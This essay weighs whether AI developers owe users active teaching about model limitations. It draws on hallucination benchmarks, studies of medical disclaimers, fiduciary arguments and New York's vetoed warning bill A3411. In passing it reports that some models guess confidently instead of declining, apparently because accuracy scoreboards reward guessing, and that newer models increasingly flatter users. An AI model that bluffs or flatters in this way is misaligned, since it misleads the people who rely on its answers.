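# Do AI developers have a duty to actively teach users about model limitations?

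## What AI models get wrong and what users are told

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok write fluent answers to almost any question, and some of those answers are false. The companies disclose this, usually in one short line near the box where users type or in a clause of the terms of service. Critics of this practice think developers have a duty to actively teach users where a model tends to fail and when to check its answers. Others think a plain notice is enough, and still others would rather developers spend the effort on making their models more accurate. Much of the dispute is about how often models are wrong, on which questions, and what the companies already tell people.

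### One wrong answer

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how long she has to return a pair of headphones, and it answers that the shop accepts returns for 30 days. The shop's actual limit is 14 days. The chatbot's answer is a hallucination, which is a plausible statement an AI model produces that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. She can't detect the error from the wording, because a chatbot states wrong and right return periods in the same way.

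A model is overconfident when it expresses more certainty than its accuracy supports. Showing this takes more than one answer. If the woman asked about 100 shops and the model answered each time without hedging, but only 70 answers were correct, the model would be overconfident. A model is well calibrated when its stated or perceived confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence would be right. Testers can check this by asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic knowledge, comes with a prompt that asks for a confidence score with every answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Ordinary chatbot answers usually don't include a score, so users infer confidence from the tone.

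Hallucination and overconfidence are faults in the model, while overreliance is a user's mistake of accepting a wrong AI answer. The woman overrelies if she leaves the headphones in a drawer until day 20. She could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct answer, which wastes her time and defeats the purpose of using the chatbot. The aim is therefore appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. A lesson that made her suspicious of everything would stop her from overrelying, but it would also lead her to reject correct answers.

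### How often models are wrong

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge. An automated agent drafts the questions from reliable texts, and people then review them (Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields including law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer without web search or other tools, and a separate model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

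The benchmark's hallucination rate has a definition that is easy to misread:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate excludes correct answers. A rate of 50% means that, on half of the questions the model failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. It does not mean that half of all the model's answers are false.

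On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of questions right. Its net score was 46 on a scale from -100 to 100, which rises with correct answers, falls with incorrect ones and is unaffected by refusals. If the net score is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 got about 22% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, would then be about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so by the same arithmetic it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but missed the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

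So the model that knows most can also be the one that misleads most often, and a user who wants to know which chatbot to trust needs at least two numbers. An older pair of OpenAI models makes the point more starkly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No specific answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
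| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The o4-mini model answered slightly more questions correctly than the other model, but it also gave almost three times as many false answers because it nearly always guessed. OpenAI attributes the guessing partly to scoreboards that rank models by accuracy.

Rates have been moving fast, and mostly down. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, as Artificial Analysis (2025) reported, and the questions have since become harder. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at 51% in September 2026, against 92% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points. But a new model is not always an improvement on this measure. Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than the model before it, and its rate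 went up 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. (These results come from the benchmark's first version, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing them directly with the November figures.)

### Why the rate depends on the question

OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal test, far below the 51% on AA-Omniscience. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the published number dropped to 2% within hours of the launch announcement and later returned to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation omitted even the number of test items. So nobody outside the company can say exactly why the two rates differ, but two causes are likely. AA-Omniscience excludes correct answers when calculating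 its rate, and its questions are deliberately hard. For the current version, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models.

Models make a different kind of error on easy questions, which they can usually answer correctly but not every time. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which tests tasks such as school arithmetic and simple reading comprehension and puts each question to the model many times. The top twelve models each answered 99.3% to 100% of the questions correctly at least once. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got every attempt right on just over 92% of the question families, so it made at least one error on roughly one family in thirteen. A user who sees a chatbot get a sum right probably overestimates how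 much that shows about its next attempt.

Most everyday questions fall between school arithmetic and obscure legal facts. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 of them to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found many of the answers reliable. When chatbots failed, they tended to present outdated information as current, and several gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. The headphones question is similar because its answer changes over time and from shop to shop. Live web search can help with such questions, though a search result can itself be out of date.

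A duty to teach would have developers tell users about patterns like these, but the information goes out of date. Gubailovsky's Russian-language article *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* reports that researchers at Stanford University checked how known weaknesses of language models had changed over the years. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Three weaknesses had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. Somebody who learned in 2023 to look out for fake citations is now watching for an error the newest models rarely make, rather than for one that has become worse.

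### What a developer could do

Developers have a range of measures open to them. In rough order of how much each asks of the developer, and with the headphones as the test case, they are:

1. A clause in the terms. The user accepts a legal text that disclaims accuracy, probably without reading it. The woman with the headphones never sees a word about errors while she is asking.
2. A general notice, meaning a fixed statement, the same for every answer, that the model can make mistakes. She sees the same line under the return period as under a birthday poem.
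3. A targeted warning, tied to a kind of question or a particular answer that is more likely to be wrong. Next to the 30 days she would find a remark that shops change their policies and that she should look at the shop's own page. The developer has to know where the model fails and recognise such a question when it arrives.
4. A confidence display: words, numbers or highlighting that show how likely an answer, or part of it, is to be right. The "30 days" might appear in a different colour from the rest of the sentence. This takes an estimate of reliability for each answer, and a badly calibrated estimate would mislead her further.
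5. Onboarding, which is instruction given to users before or during their first use of a product. A new user might have to find the mistake in a sample answer before starting.
6. A training course, separate from the product and longer, which she would have to seek out or which an employer might assign.

The order is only approximate. A video course that few people watch may well cost a developer less than a confidence display that works. The list still helps show where people disagree. Those who think a plain notice is enough would go no further than the second measure, while a duty to teach would require a measure further down the list.

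Google tried an early version of the fourth measure in 2023 with Bard, the forerunner of Gemini. Users could press a button to check an answer against the web, and Google then coloured sentences green if it could link them to a page and brown if the information had no known origin. Google said it didn't run the check automatically because people used Bard for many things, such as poems and emails, that needed no checking. Raicu, who recounts this explanation in *Certainly, Here is a Blog Post* (2024), objects that it does nothing for people whose questions do need checking. The button also left users to decide when to check, so they had to suspect a problem before the colours could reveal it.

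### What the companies tell users now

The notices on the main chatbots are brief and similar. ChatGPT's read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" when Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* quoted it in 2025. Gemini attaches a permanent footnote to conversations, "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it," according to BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*. Claude's chat window says "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses," according to Toolnavs' *Claude's three most common prompts*. Grok's warning, by contrast, was in its terms and not on the screen where users write their prompts, according to Campbell (2026). That November 2026 report, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, says ChatGPT does display one on screen.

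OpenAI's notice was a little more specific in May 2023, when it read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Willison (2023), a software developer and blogger, called this clearly inadequate because ChatGPT would also defend an invented claim by inventing more. The present version drops the list of subjects and adds an instruction to check. It leaves the user to decide what counts as "important info", and the woman with the headphones may reasonably feel that a return period does not. She can't tell from the notice that errors are more likely about shop policies than about, say, the boiling point of water.

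Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a collection of design examples, gives a more favorable account of Gemini's footnote. It presents the footnote as an example of the guideline "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do" and says it could reduce overreliance, but cautions that such measures can backfire and need testing with real users. This reading is charitable, since the footnote contains no information about how well Gemini does anything.

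The placement of warnings varies as much as their wording. Google's search engine shows AI Overviews, machine-written summaries above the ordinary results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) recorded that in November 2025 the company was testing a larger notice beneath them, advising users to check information in several places and offering a button for learning more. For health questions, though, readers had to click before any disclaimer appeared. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, criticised this design in the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*.

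Warnings in the terms of service can be far blunter than those on screen. Microsoft's terms for its Copilot assistant said "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice, according to TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs*. Microsoft sells Copilot for office work, so this is hard to read as an attempt to teach users. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) treats such language as protection for the company: OpenAI reworded its policy on legal and medical advice in October 2025, and ChatGPT kept drafting contracts for anyone who requested one.

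Users can find better explanations a few clicks away. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that "Confidence isn't reliability" and lists specific weak points, including events after the model's training data ends and websites it cannot open. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* explains that Claude can produce quotations that look authoritative but have no basis in fact. It advises users to scrutinise high-stakes advice and, when Claude has searched the web, to open the sources it cites. This is close to what advocates of a duty to teach want people to know. But the title of Anthropic's page suggests that the people who find it have already noticed a wrong answer.

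Developers also offer courses. OpenAI Academy, the company's free learning site, has a lesson called *Responsible and safe use of AI*, which explains that models predict text from patterns in their training data, may produce incorrect information and need careful handling. Anthropic's free AI Fluency courses give more attention to judgement, and one of their four themes, discernment, covers how to evaluate a model's output. Both companies' courses are voluntary, and people have to know that AI use is a skill worth studying before they sign up, so the courses probably attract those who need them least.

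Nick Turley, the OpenAI executive in charge of ChatGPT, said that until the product is provably more reliable than a human expert in every field, "we'll continue to advise users to double-check the answers," as The Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source* reported. That leaves open how much OpenAI must do to help users know when to check.

### Three questions and two kinds of company

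"Must" can mean several things here, and arguments about warnings often shift between them. One question is whether developers morally owe users this help, whatever the law provides. Another is what existing law requires. Sellers and makers already have a duty to warn, a legal obligation to tell users of risks that are not obvious, and a court may or may not find that it covers a chatbot's errors. A third question is whether legislators should impose a new requirement. Someone can think that developers have a moral duty to teach and still oppose a statute, for instance because they expect the legislature to write a bad one. The New York bill whose veto Campbell reported addressed only the third question, and it was modest, since it would have required no more than a general notice.

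In 2023 a lawyer submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Many commentators replied that the lawyer should have read the warning on the screen, but Willison thought the warning was inadequate. Both views can be right, because the lawyer was to blame for being careless, but OpenAI may also have owed its users a better explanation.

It also matters whether the duty would fall on the developer, which builds the model, or the deployer, which offers it to users in its own product or service. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. If the headphone shop puts an assistant built on Claude on its website, Anthropic is the developer and the shop is the deployer. The customer may never learn that Claude is involved, let alone see Anthropic's notice or help page. Neither company can teach the customer much alone, because Anthropic can measure how often the model invents an answer, but the shop knows its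 own return policy and what its customers tend to ask.

TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) points out that people may also give more weight to a chatbot that appears to speak for their bank, hospital or employer than to a general-purpose one, particularly on benefits, medical guidance and legal rights. If a shop's assistant gets the shop's own return period wrong, customers may be less likely to doubt it than if ChatGPT made the same mistake, and less likely to see the developer's warning.

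## The case for a duty to teach

The main argument for a duty to teach starts from unequal knowledge. Developers know far more than users about where a model goes wrong, and users rely on it anyway, partly because developers encourage them to. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers know, or could find out, which kinds of question their models tend to get wrong.
2. Users can't see this for themselves, because false answers read like true ones.
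3. Developers design and market chatbots in ways that invite trust.
4. Teaching users about the errors would cost developers little.
5. Anyone who invites people to rely on something, knows of a hidden fault in it and could easily explain the fault owes them that explanation.

Step 5 is the only moral claim in the argument, and it is familiar from ordinary life. Someone who lends a neighbour a ladder with a cracked rung should say which rung is cracked. A general warning that ladders can break would be true but unhelpful. The other steps are factual claims, and some have much better support than others.

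### What developers know and users can't see

The philosopher Lange (2026) points out in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that users have no access to a developer's training data, test procedures or monitoring, so they can't verify that a system is working in their interests. The woman with the headphones sees only one answer, while the developer has its test results and, if it chooses to look, patterns across all its users' conversations.

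On Lange's view, a developer has a duty to investigate, and breaches it by failing to gather knowledge within its reach, even if no harm follows. Probably nobody at Anthropic has tested Claude on the return policies of headphone shops, but Lange wouldn't accept this as an excuse if the company could have found out how Claude performs. Lange is thinking of slow psychological harms that show up only across many conversations. Factual errors are easier to measure, so the point applies to them at least as well.

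Users may be unable to tell from a model's answer that it has missed a mistake. In September 2025 the British consumer group Which? asked several AI tools how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". The allowance for an Isa, a tax-free savings account, was £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the planted mistake and advised on investing the full £25,000, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. A saver who believed the allowance was £25,000 would have found nothing in ChatGPT's answer to suggest otherwise.

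Knowing that chatbots make mistakes doesn't necessarily enable users to spot them. Consumers International's *Can we trust AI chatbots?* describes a 2024 experiment in which 35 consumer organisations from 19 countries tried out chatbots, and concludes that consumers know about the risks but have limited ability to test answers. The participants were consumer advocates who rated their own digital skills highly, so the conclusion is expert opinion about ordinary users, not a measurement of them.

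Some people accept these points but still reject a duty to teach. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) argues that the public is poorly equipped to assess medical content, that literacy efforts therefore put the burden on the wrong people, and that reliability has to come first. This is a fair objection to lessons that try to turn users into fact-checkers, but users don't need medical knowledge to learn to recognise a risky kind of question and open another source.

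### An invitation to trust

Microsoft described its Bing chatbot as "like having a research assistant, personal planner, and creative partner", but told the same users in a disclaimer to double-check the facts before making decisions. The Oxford academics Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) collected several such pairs in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* They conclude that companies encourage people to believe chatbots and then warn them only meekly, in notices that are easy to miss. Companies can do this without making false claims, which would be a matter for the regulators who police exaggerated AI claims.

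Training probably adds to the effect. Developers tune models using people's ratings of answers, and Wachter and colleagues cite early experiments in which raters found assertive answers more believable. That would make the confident tone partly the result of developers' choices. But Wachter and colleagues propose to remedy what they call "careless speech" with a legal duty to make models more truthful, not a duty to teach users about the models' limitations.

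Lange goes further, arguing that the invitation to trust makes the developer a fiduciary. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has discretion over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. In Lange's view, a developer takes on this role by building an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and encourages the user to rely on it over weeks or months. Fiduciary law typically recognises such an undertaking even where a contract disavows it. If Lange is right, Microsoft can't escape the role by stating in its terms that Copilot is for entertainment only.

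One of a fiduciary's duties is candour, which means disclosing the facts that people need to protect themselves. This is close to a duty to teach but requires less. Lange thinks that model cards (technical documents about a model's tests and limits) and terms of service already satisfy part of the duty, and the measures Lange proposes under candour mostly concern changes to the product, such as advance notice of them. Advocates of teaching must also argue that making the facts available somewhere isn't enough. The fiduciary label is also contested, though the ladder argument doesn't depend on it. Lange acknowledges critics of earlier, broader proposals, who doubt that anyone could enforce such duties at scale and fear that the label would displace stronger regulation.

 

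Writing a lesson on model limitations is fairly easy, since OpenAI and Anthropic already have help pages on the subject. It is harder to keep a lesson current and get people to look at it. The 2026 update of *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million and calls the notice under its input box too vague to affect them. A one-minute lesson for that many people would take 15 million hours, and whether that time is well spent depends on what they gain. The lesson could also reduce use of the product, which would hurt the developer but not give it much of an excuse for not teaching.

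### What the knowledge is worth

A user should check an answer when the probability of an error times the loss it would cause exceeds the cost of checking:

$$p \times L > c$$

Suppose someone asks a chatbot 100 questions at work. The model gets 1% of the 80 common questions wrong, and 21% of the 20 that ask for citations. An error costs $500. A check costs $15 and, for now, always succeeds. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 3%, because 3% of $500 is $15. The expected loss is $5 for a common question, which isn't worth checking, and $105 for a citation, which is.

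| What the user checks | Cost of checks | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 20 answers picked at random | $300 | $2,000 | $2,300 |
| Everything | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Only the 20 citations | $300 | $400 | $700 |

A general notice can't produce the result in the last row, because it can make people check more or less but gives them no reason to pick the citations. Even a notice that disclosed the average error rate, 5%, would lead a careful user to check everything. Checking 20 citations saves $1,600 more than checking 20 random answers, and to make that choice, the user needs only one fact about where the model fails. A short lesson or a targeted warning next to each citation could supply that fact.

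With these error rates and this cost of checking, selective checking is best only if an error costs between about $71 and $1,500. Below that range, no answer is worth checking, so someone who asks for birthday poems gains nothing from learning where the model fails. Above it, even answers to common questions are worth checking, and a general notice could tell users to always check. Teaching people where a model fails therefore matters most for moderately costly mistakes, like a missed return deadline on expensive headphones or a wrong figure in a client's report.

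Checks also miss errors. If a check catches only half of them, checking everything costs $2,750, which is more than checking nothing would cost, while checking only the citations costs $1,750. A useful lesson therefore has to cover how to check as well as when.

The 21% is an assumption, but a plausible one. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated between 18.2% and 50.0% of the references it gave about this skin condition. But the newest models hardly ever invent references, according to the Stanford research that Gubailovsky described. If the error rate for citations fell to 2%, a user who still followed the old lesson would spend $700, compared with $600 for checking nothing. A developer that teaches users about limitations therefore has to update its lessons as models change, or they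 will start to cost users money.

### Consent and understanding

A second argument appeals to autonomy, people's authority over their own decisions, and takes informed consent in medicine as its model. Consent requires the doctor to disclose the risks of an operation and the patient to understand them. A patient may hear the risks and sign the form without understanding what could go wrong. By this standard, a clause about a model's limitations in the terms of service is not enough, because at best it discloses them without ensuring that users understand them.

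Someone who relies on a chatbot without understanding its limits has taken a risk she didn't choose, even if every answer turns out to be right, so this argument doesn't depend on financial loss. Lange likewise holds that a developer can wrong users without harming them. Lange's duty of candour applies at the start, when users need information to give informed consent, and again whenever the product changes in a way that matters to them, including through model updates. A lesson at sign-up wouldn't be enough if the next model failed on different questions.

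The medical comparison has limits. A surgeon explains the risks of one operation, but a chatbot user may ask about taxes and then about a rash, so no single conversation could cover all the risks. Patients may also decline to hear the details, and a compulsory lesson for users would conflict with an argument from autonomy. That argument better supports a prominent explanation that users can skip.

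Some users also can't use the information. Standard informed consent assumes that people can rationally evaluate a tool's limitations, and *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) argues that this assumption doesn't hold for people in a crisis. Developers owe people in that state more than teaching.

### The disappearing medical disclaimers

Developers could, in principle, do all this voluntarily. The best-known evidence that they won't comes from Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. Between February and April 2025 they put 500 medical questions, based on what patients commonly search for, to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They asked every question three times and counted the answers containing a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model isn't qualified to give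 medical advice. Older models were still available, so the team could compare them by year of release:

| Release year | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo only | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Nine models from all five companies | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 | 0.97% |

GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers. The team also showed models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and reports that the share of responses with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own details, because Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, which would put a simple average of the four 2025 models near 10%.

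The text results are consistent, but they show less than the headline suggests. Only one model represents 2022. Sharma and colleagues also didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and they tested the models through the companies' programming interfaces, so the results don't cover the fixed notices in the consumer apps. For images, disclaimers became rarer as diagnostic accuracy rose, so developers may have dropped some of them because the models had improved.

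Later studies suggest that models mostly stopped describing their own limits but kept sending people to professionals. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025. The models advised seeing a medical professional in 97% of answers, with more urgent advice for more urgent cases. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. About 85% recommended a professional, but only 11% contained a statement that the model was not a doctor or not qualified. Twenty-one models made such a statement in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%.

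Flathers and colleagues found no clear trend across model generations, so their results don't confirm a steady decline in disclaimers, but rates did fall sharply in some model families. When the prompt came from a patient, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the disclaimer in 31% of answers and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 1%. Wording and setting also seem to matter a great deal. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o included disclaimers in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays, although Sharma and colleagues had found almost none in its late-2024 versions.

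Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people use AI, suspects a commercial motive. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pataranutaporn told O'Donnell that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less and use the product more, and that if you leave the judging to users, you can "basically free yourself of the obligation to provide the correct advice." The disclaimer counts can't establish a motive, but they do show that the amount of warning varies widely between models and can drop sharply from one version to the next, which is reason enough not to rely on developers' goodwill.

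Restoring the old disclaimers, however, wouldn't teach users about a model's limitations. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear relationship with the share that were potentially harmful. A user who relied on disclaimers to decide which answers to check would have done little better than the one who checks 20 answers at random.

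### How far the duty would reach

Nobody can guarantee that a user understands, so a workable duty has to be about effort. The checking example suggests that a developer should keep adding to a lesson only as long as the addition saves typical users more than the time it takes. That favours two or three facts about the largest weak spots over a full course. Training trials are needed to find out whether people act on such lessons. Lange would also ask more of a companion app than of an office tool, because it invites deeper reliance. Lange would have independent reviewers examine a developer's claim that a safeguard costs too much.

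Public officials have asked for less than active teaching. In December 2025, a coalition of US state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to protect users who "may not realize the dangers", in the words of the Pennsylvania Attorney General. The attorneys general wanted clear warnings permanently visible on the screen where people type, according to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025). The letter was mainly about flattering and delusional answers, and a general notice might well satisfy the request for warnings.

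BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* warns against deploying chatbots without public education, which schools or governments could also provide. But a school can't know what changed in last week's model. Developers also sometimes have the advice users need but give it to someone other than the users. After the Isa test, for example, OpenAI told Which? that it recommends selecting ChatGPT's built-in search tool when researching products. Laughlin notes that such options are often off by default.

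When the developer and the deployer are different companies, Lange assigns duties according to control, so companies that share control share the duties. For the headphone shop's assistant, Anthropic would tell the shop where Claude tends to fail, and the shop would tell customers to confirm return periods on its policy page. Meta did something similar with Llama 2, a model for other companies to build on. Wachter and colleagues record that Meta gave no consumer disclaimer and directed those companies to a guide on responsible use. But a shop can ignore such a guide, so the developer would probably have to make passing on the warnings a condition of access. Lange leaves open what happens when people download a model and run it themselves, since the developer no longer controls it.

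The case for a duty to teach also covers people who pay nothing, because the gap in knowledge between company and user is the same at any price. The neighbour with the cracked ladder isn't charging either, and Lange's undertaking comes from the design of the product, not from a sale. Which? later put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five AI tools and scored their accuracy between 58% and 67%. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative. Without paid versions for comparison, the test can't show that free users get worse answers, but it gives no reason to think they need less help.

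Price matters more when weighing the cost of the duty, because an expensive duty could lead companies to restrict free access. Reis and colleagues cite a survey in which people without regular primary care were particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice. Those people may also gain least from being told to check a chatbot's answers. If a check means a $150 appointment instead of $15 worth of time, the threshold for checking in the example rises from 3% to 30%, and even the citations are no longer worth checking. A user in that position needs a more accurate model or a cheaper way to check.

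## The case against requiring more than a notice

People who think a plain notice is enough say a developer has done its part once it tells users that its chatbot makes mistakes, because adults who know a source is fallible can decide for themselves how far to trust it. They also doubt that more warnings would help, since people ignore messages they see every day, and they worry that a law requiring more would penalise companies for breaking a rule nobody can define. In 2026 New York nearly made a plain notice compulsory, and opponents used most of these arguments even against that requirement.

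### Who should do the checking

A developer can usually estimate how likely an error is, but not how much it would matter to the person asking. Someone who asks ChatGPT for an actor's date of birth may need it for a pub quiz or for an obituary. Only that person knows which, so only they can decide whether to check the answer elsewhere. This is the best reason to hold adults responsible for checking, and it fits how people treat other fallible sources, such as search results or a well-read friend. It has some appeal in court too. In 2025 a Georgia judge gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings when ruling for OpenAI in a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters.

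But even if the obituary writer is responsible for the decision, they still need to know how often the model gets dates of birth wrong, and "ChatGPT can make mistakes" gives no indication of that.

Another argument is that everybody already knows chatbots make mistakes. If so, the notice is as redundant as a lesson would be, because the notice tells users nothing else. Surveys can measure how many people know this, but a person can know it and still not know which answers to doubt.

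The trade groups put more weight on warning fatigue. NetChoice, an association of internet companies that includes Meta and YouTube, opposed a New York bill on social media labels in its *Testimony in Opposition to NY S. 4505*, arguing in part that users become desensitised to repeated messages. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) says the same about AI notices in *A 3411* (2026), citing research on cookie banners and on nurses who grow tired of equipment alarms. Experiments with AI warnings are better evidence than either comparison. But even if the trade groups are right, fatigue would be a reason to warn less often and more specifically. It would hardly favour a permanent notice under the text box over a lesson that a user sees once.

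### New York's A3411

New York's bill to require warnings began with false accusations by Meta's chatbot. In April 2024, reporters at City & State, a New York politics magazine, gave the chatbot the names of more than a dozen state legislators, each with the words "sexual harassment". For most of them it invented allegations, investigations and punishments (City & State, *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment*, 2024). One answer involved a state senator who doesn't exist. When the reporters asked directly whether a legislator had faced accusations, the chatbot often replied correctly that it could find none. New York's attorney general wrote to Meta the next day demanding answers (City & State, 2024). Two of the legislators, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and state Senator Kristen Gonzalez, led the panels that handle AI legislation, and they introduced the bill.

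Meta responded that its features already included a warning that AI "might return inaccurate or inappropriate outputs". If that's right, the product that prompted the bill already carried roughly the warning the bill would require. A warning to users also does little for someone like Vanel, whose reputation suffers when other people read the chatbot's answer.

The bill became milder on its way through the legislature. It originally set a penalty of $25,000, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026). The amended text of May 2025, the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 3411-A* (2025), set a maximum of $1,000 but still required a warning "reasonably calculated to consistently apprise" users that outputs may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate". The sponsors dropped both phrases that June. The final version, *Assembly Bill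 3411-B* (2025), required the owner, licensee or operator of a generative AI system to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice" that its outputs "may be inaccurate". The maximum penalty was $1,000 per violation, and each user who didn't get the notice counted separately. Users couldn't sue under the bill, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out. The Assembly passed it on 28 January 2026 and the Senate on 9 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3411* (2025).

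Trade groups then asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. Campbell reports that the groups represented companies including OpenAI and Meta, and that Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied the governor. Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026. She wrote that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI", but that this bill imposed the same notice on every generative system "regardless of context". It would have covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, and she thought it might conflict with federal protections for free speech.

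Vanel replied that he had worked with the industry on language flexible enough for different platforms, and that he hoped for a compromise in 2027. He told Campbell he hoped above all that Hochul agreed some kind of disclosure was needed. Hochul could have narrowed the bill without rejecting it. Clark (2026) reports in *Full list* that she acted on a batch of 61 bills that month, vetoing 21 and approving at least five others after lawmakers agreed to amend them the following year.

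### Too vague and too rigid

In its letter of 25 August 2026 asking for the veto, CCIA objects to wording that the sponsors had deleted more than a year earlier. It quotes "inaccurate and/or inappropriate" and "consistently apprise" as the bill's current language. Those quotations were accurate in May 2025, when CCIA sent a nearly identical letter, *A 3411* (2025), so it apparently reused the text. An official summary may have contributed to the mistake. The web page for the companion bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S934A* (2025), still said the amended version would "consistently apprise" users, though it no longer mentioned inappropriate outputs.

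Two of CCIA's objections depend on the deleted words. One is that "inappropriate" is undefined. The other is that a voice assistant might have to speak a warning before every response to apprise users "consistently".

Other complaints about vagueness still hold. The American Fintech Council, which represents financial technology companies and banks, quotes the right version of the bill in *NY: AFC Request to Veto Artificial Intelligence Warning Legislation* (2026) and points out that "display" presumes a screen, so a company with a telephone assistant wouldn't know when to give the warning. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that the bill never defines "clearly and conspicuously", although New York's law on personalised prices does. If the headphone shop's website has an assistant built on Claude, Anthropic might count as the owner and the shop as the operator, and the bill doesn't say which of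 them has to give the warning. Alston & Bird advised businesses to settle this in their contracts.

CCIA also asks what counts as an "instance" of failing to give notice. If a chatbot had 100,000 users in New York and no notice, the penalty could reach $100 million at one instance per user, and more if every conversation counted. But a company could avoid the penalty by putting one legible line on the screen, as OpenAI already does. Open-ended liability is a much better objection to a statute that required developers to make users understand where a model fails. Nobody could say in advance how much understanding was enough, and a cautious company might give users excessive instruction to protect itself.

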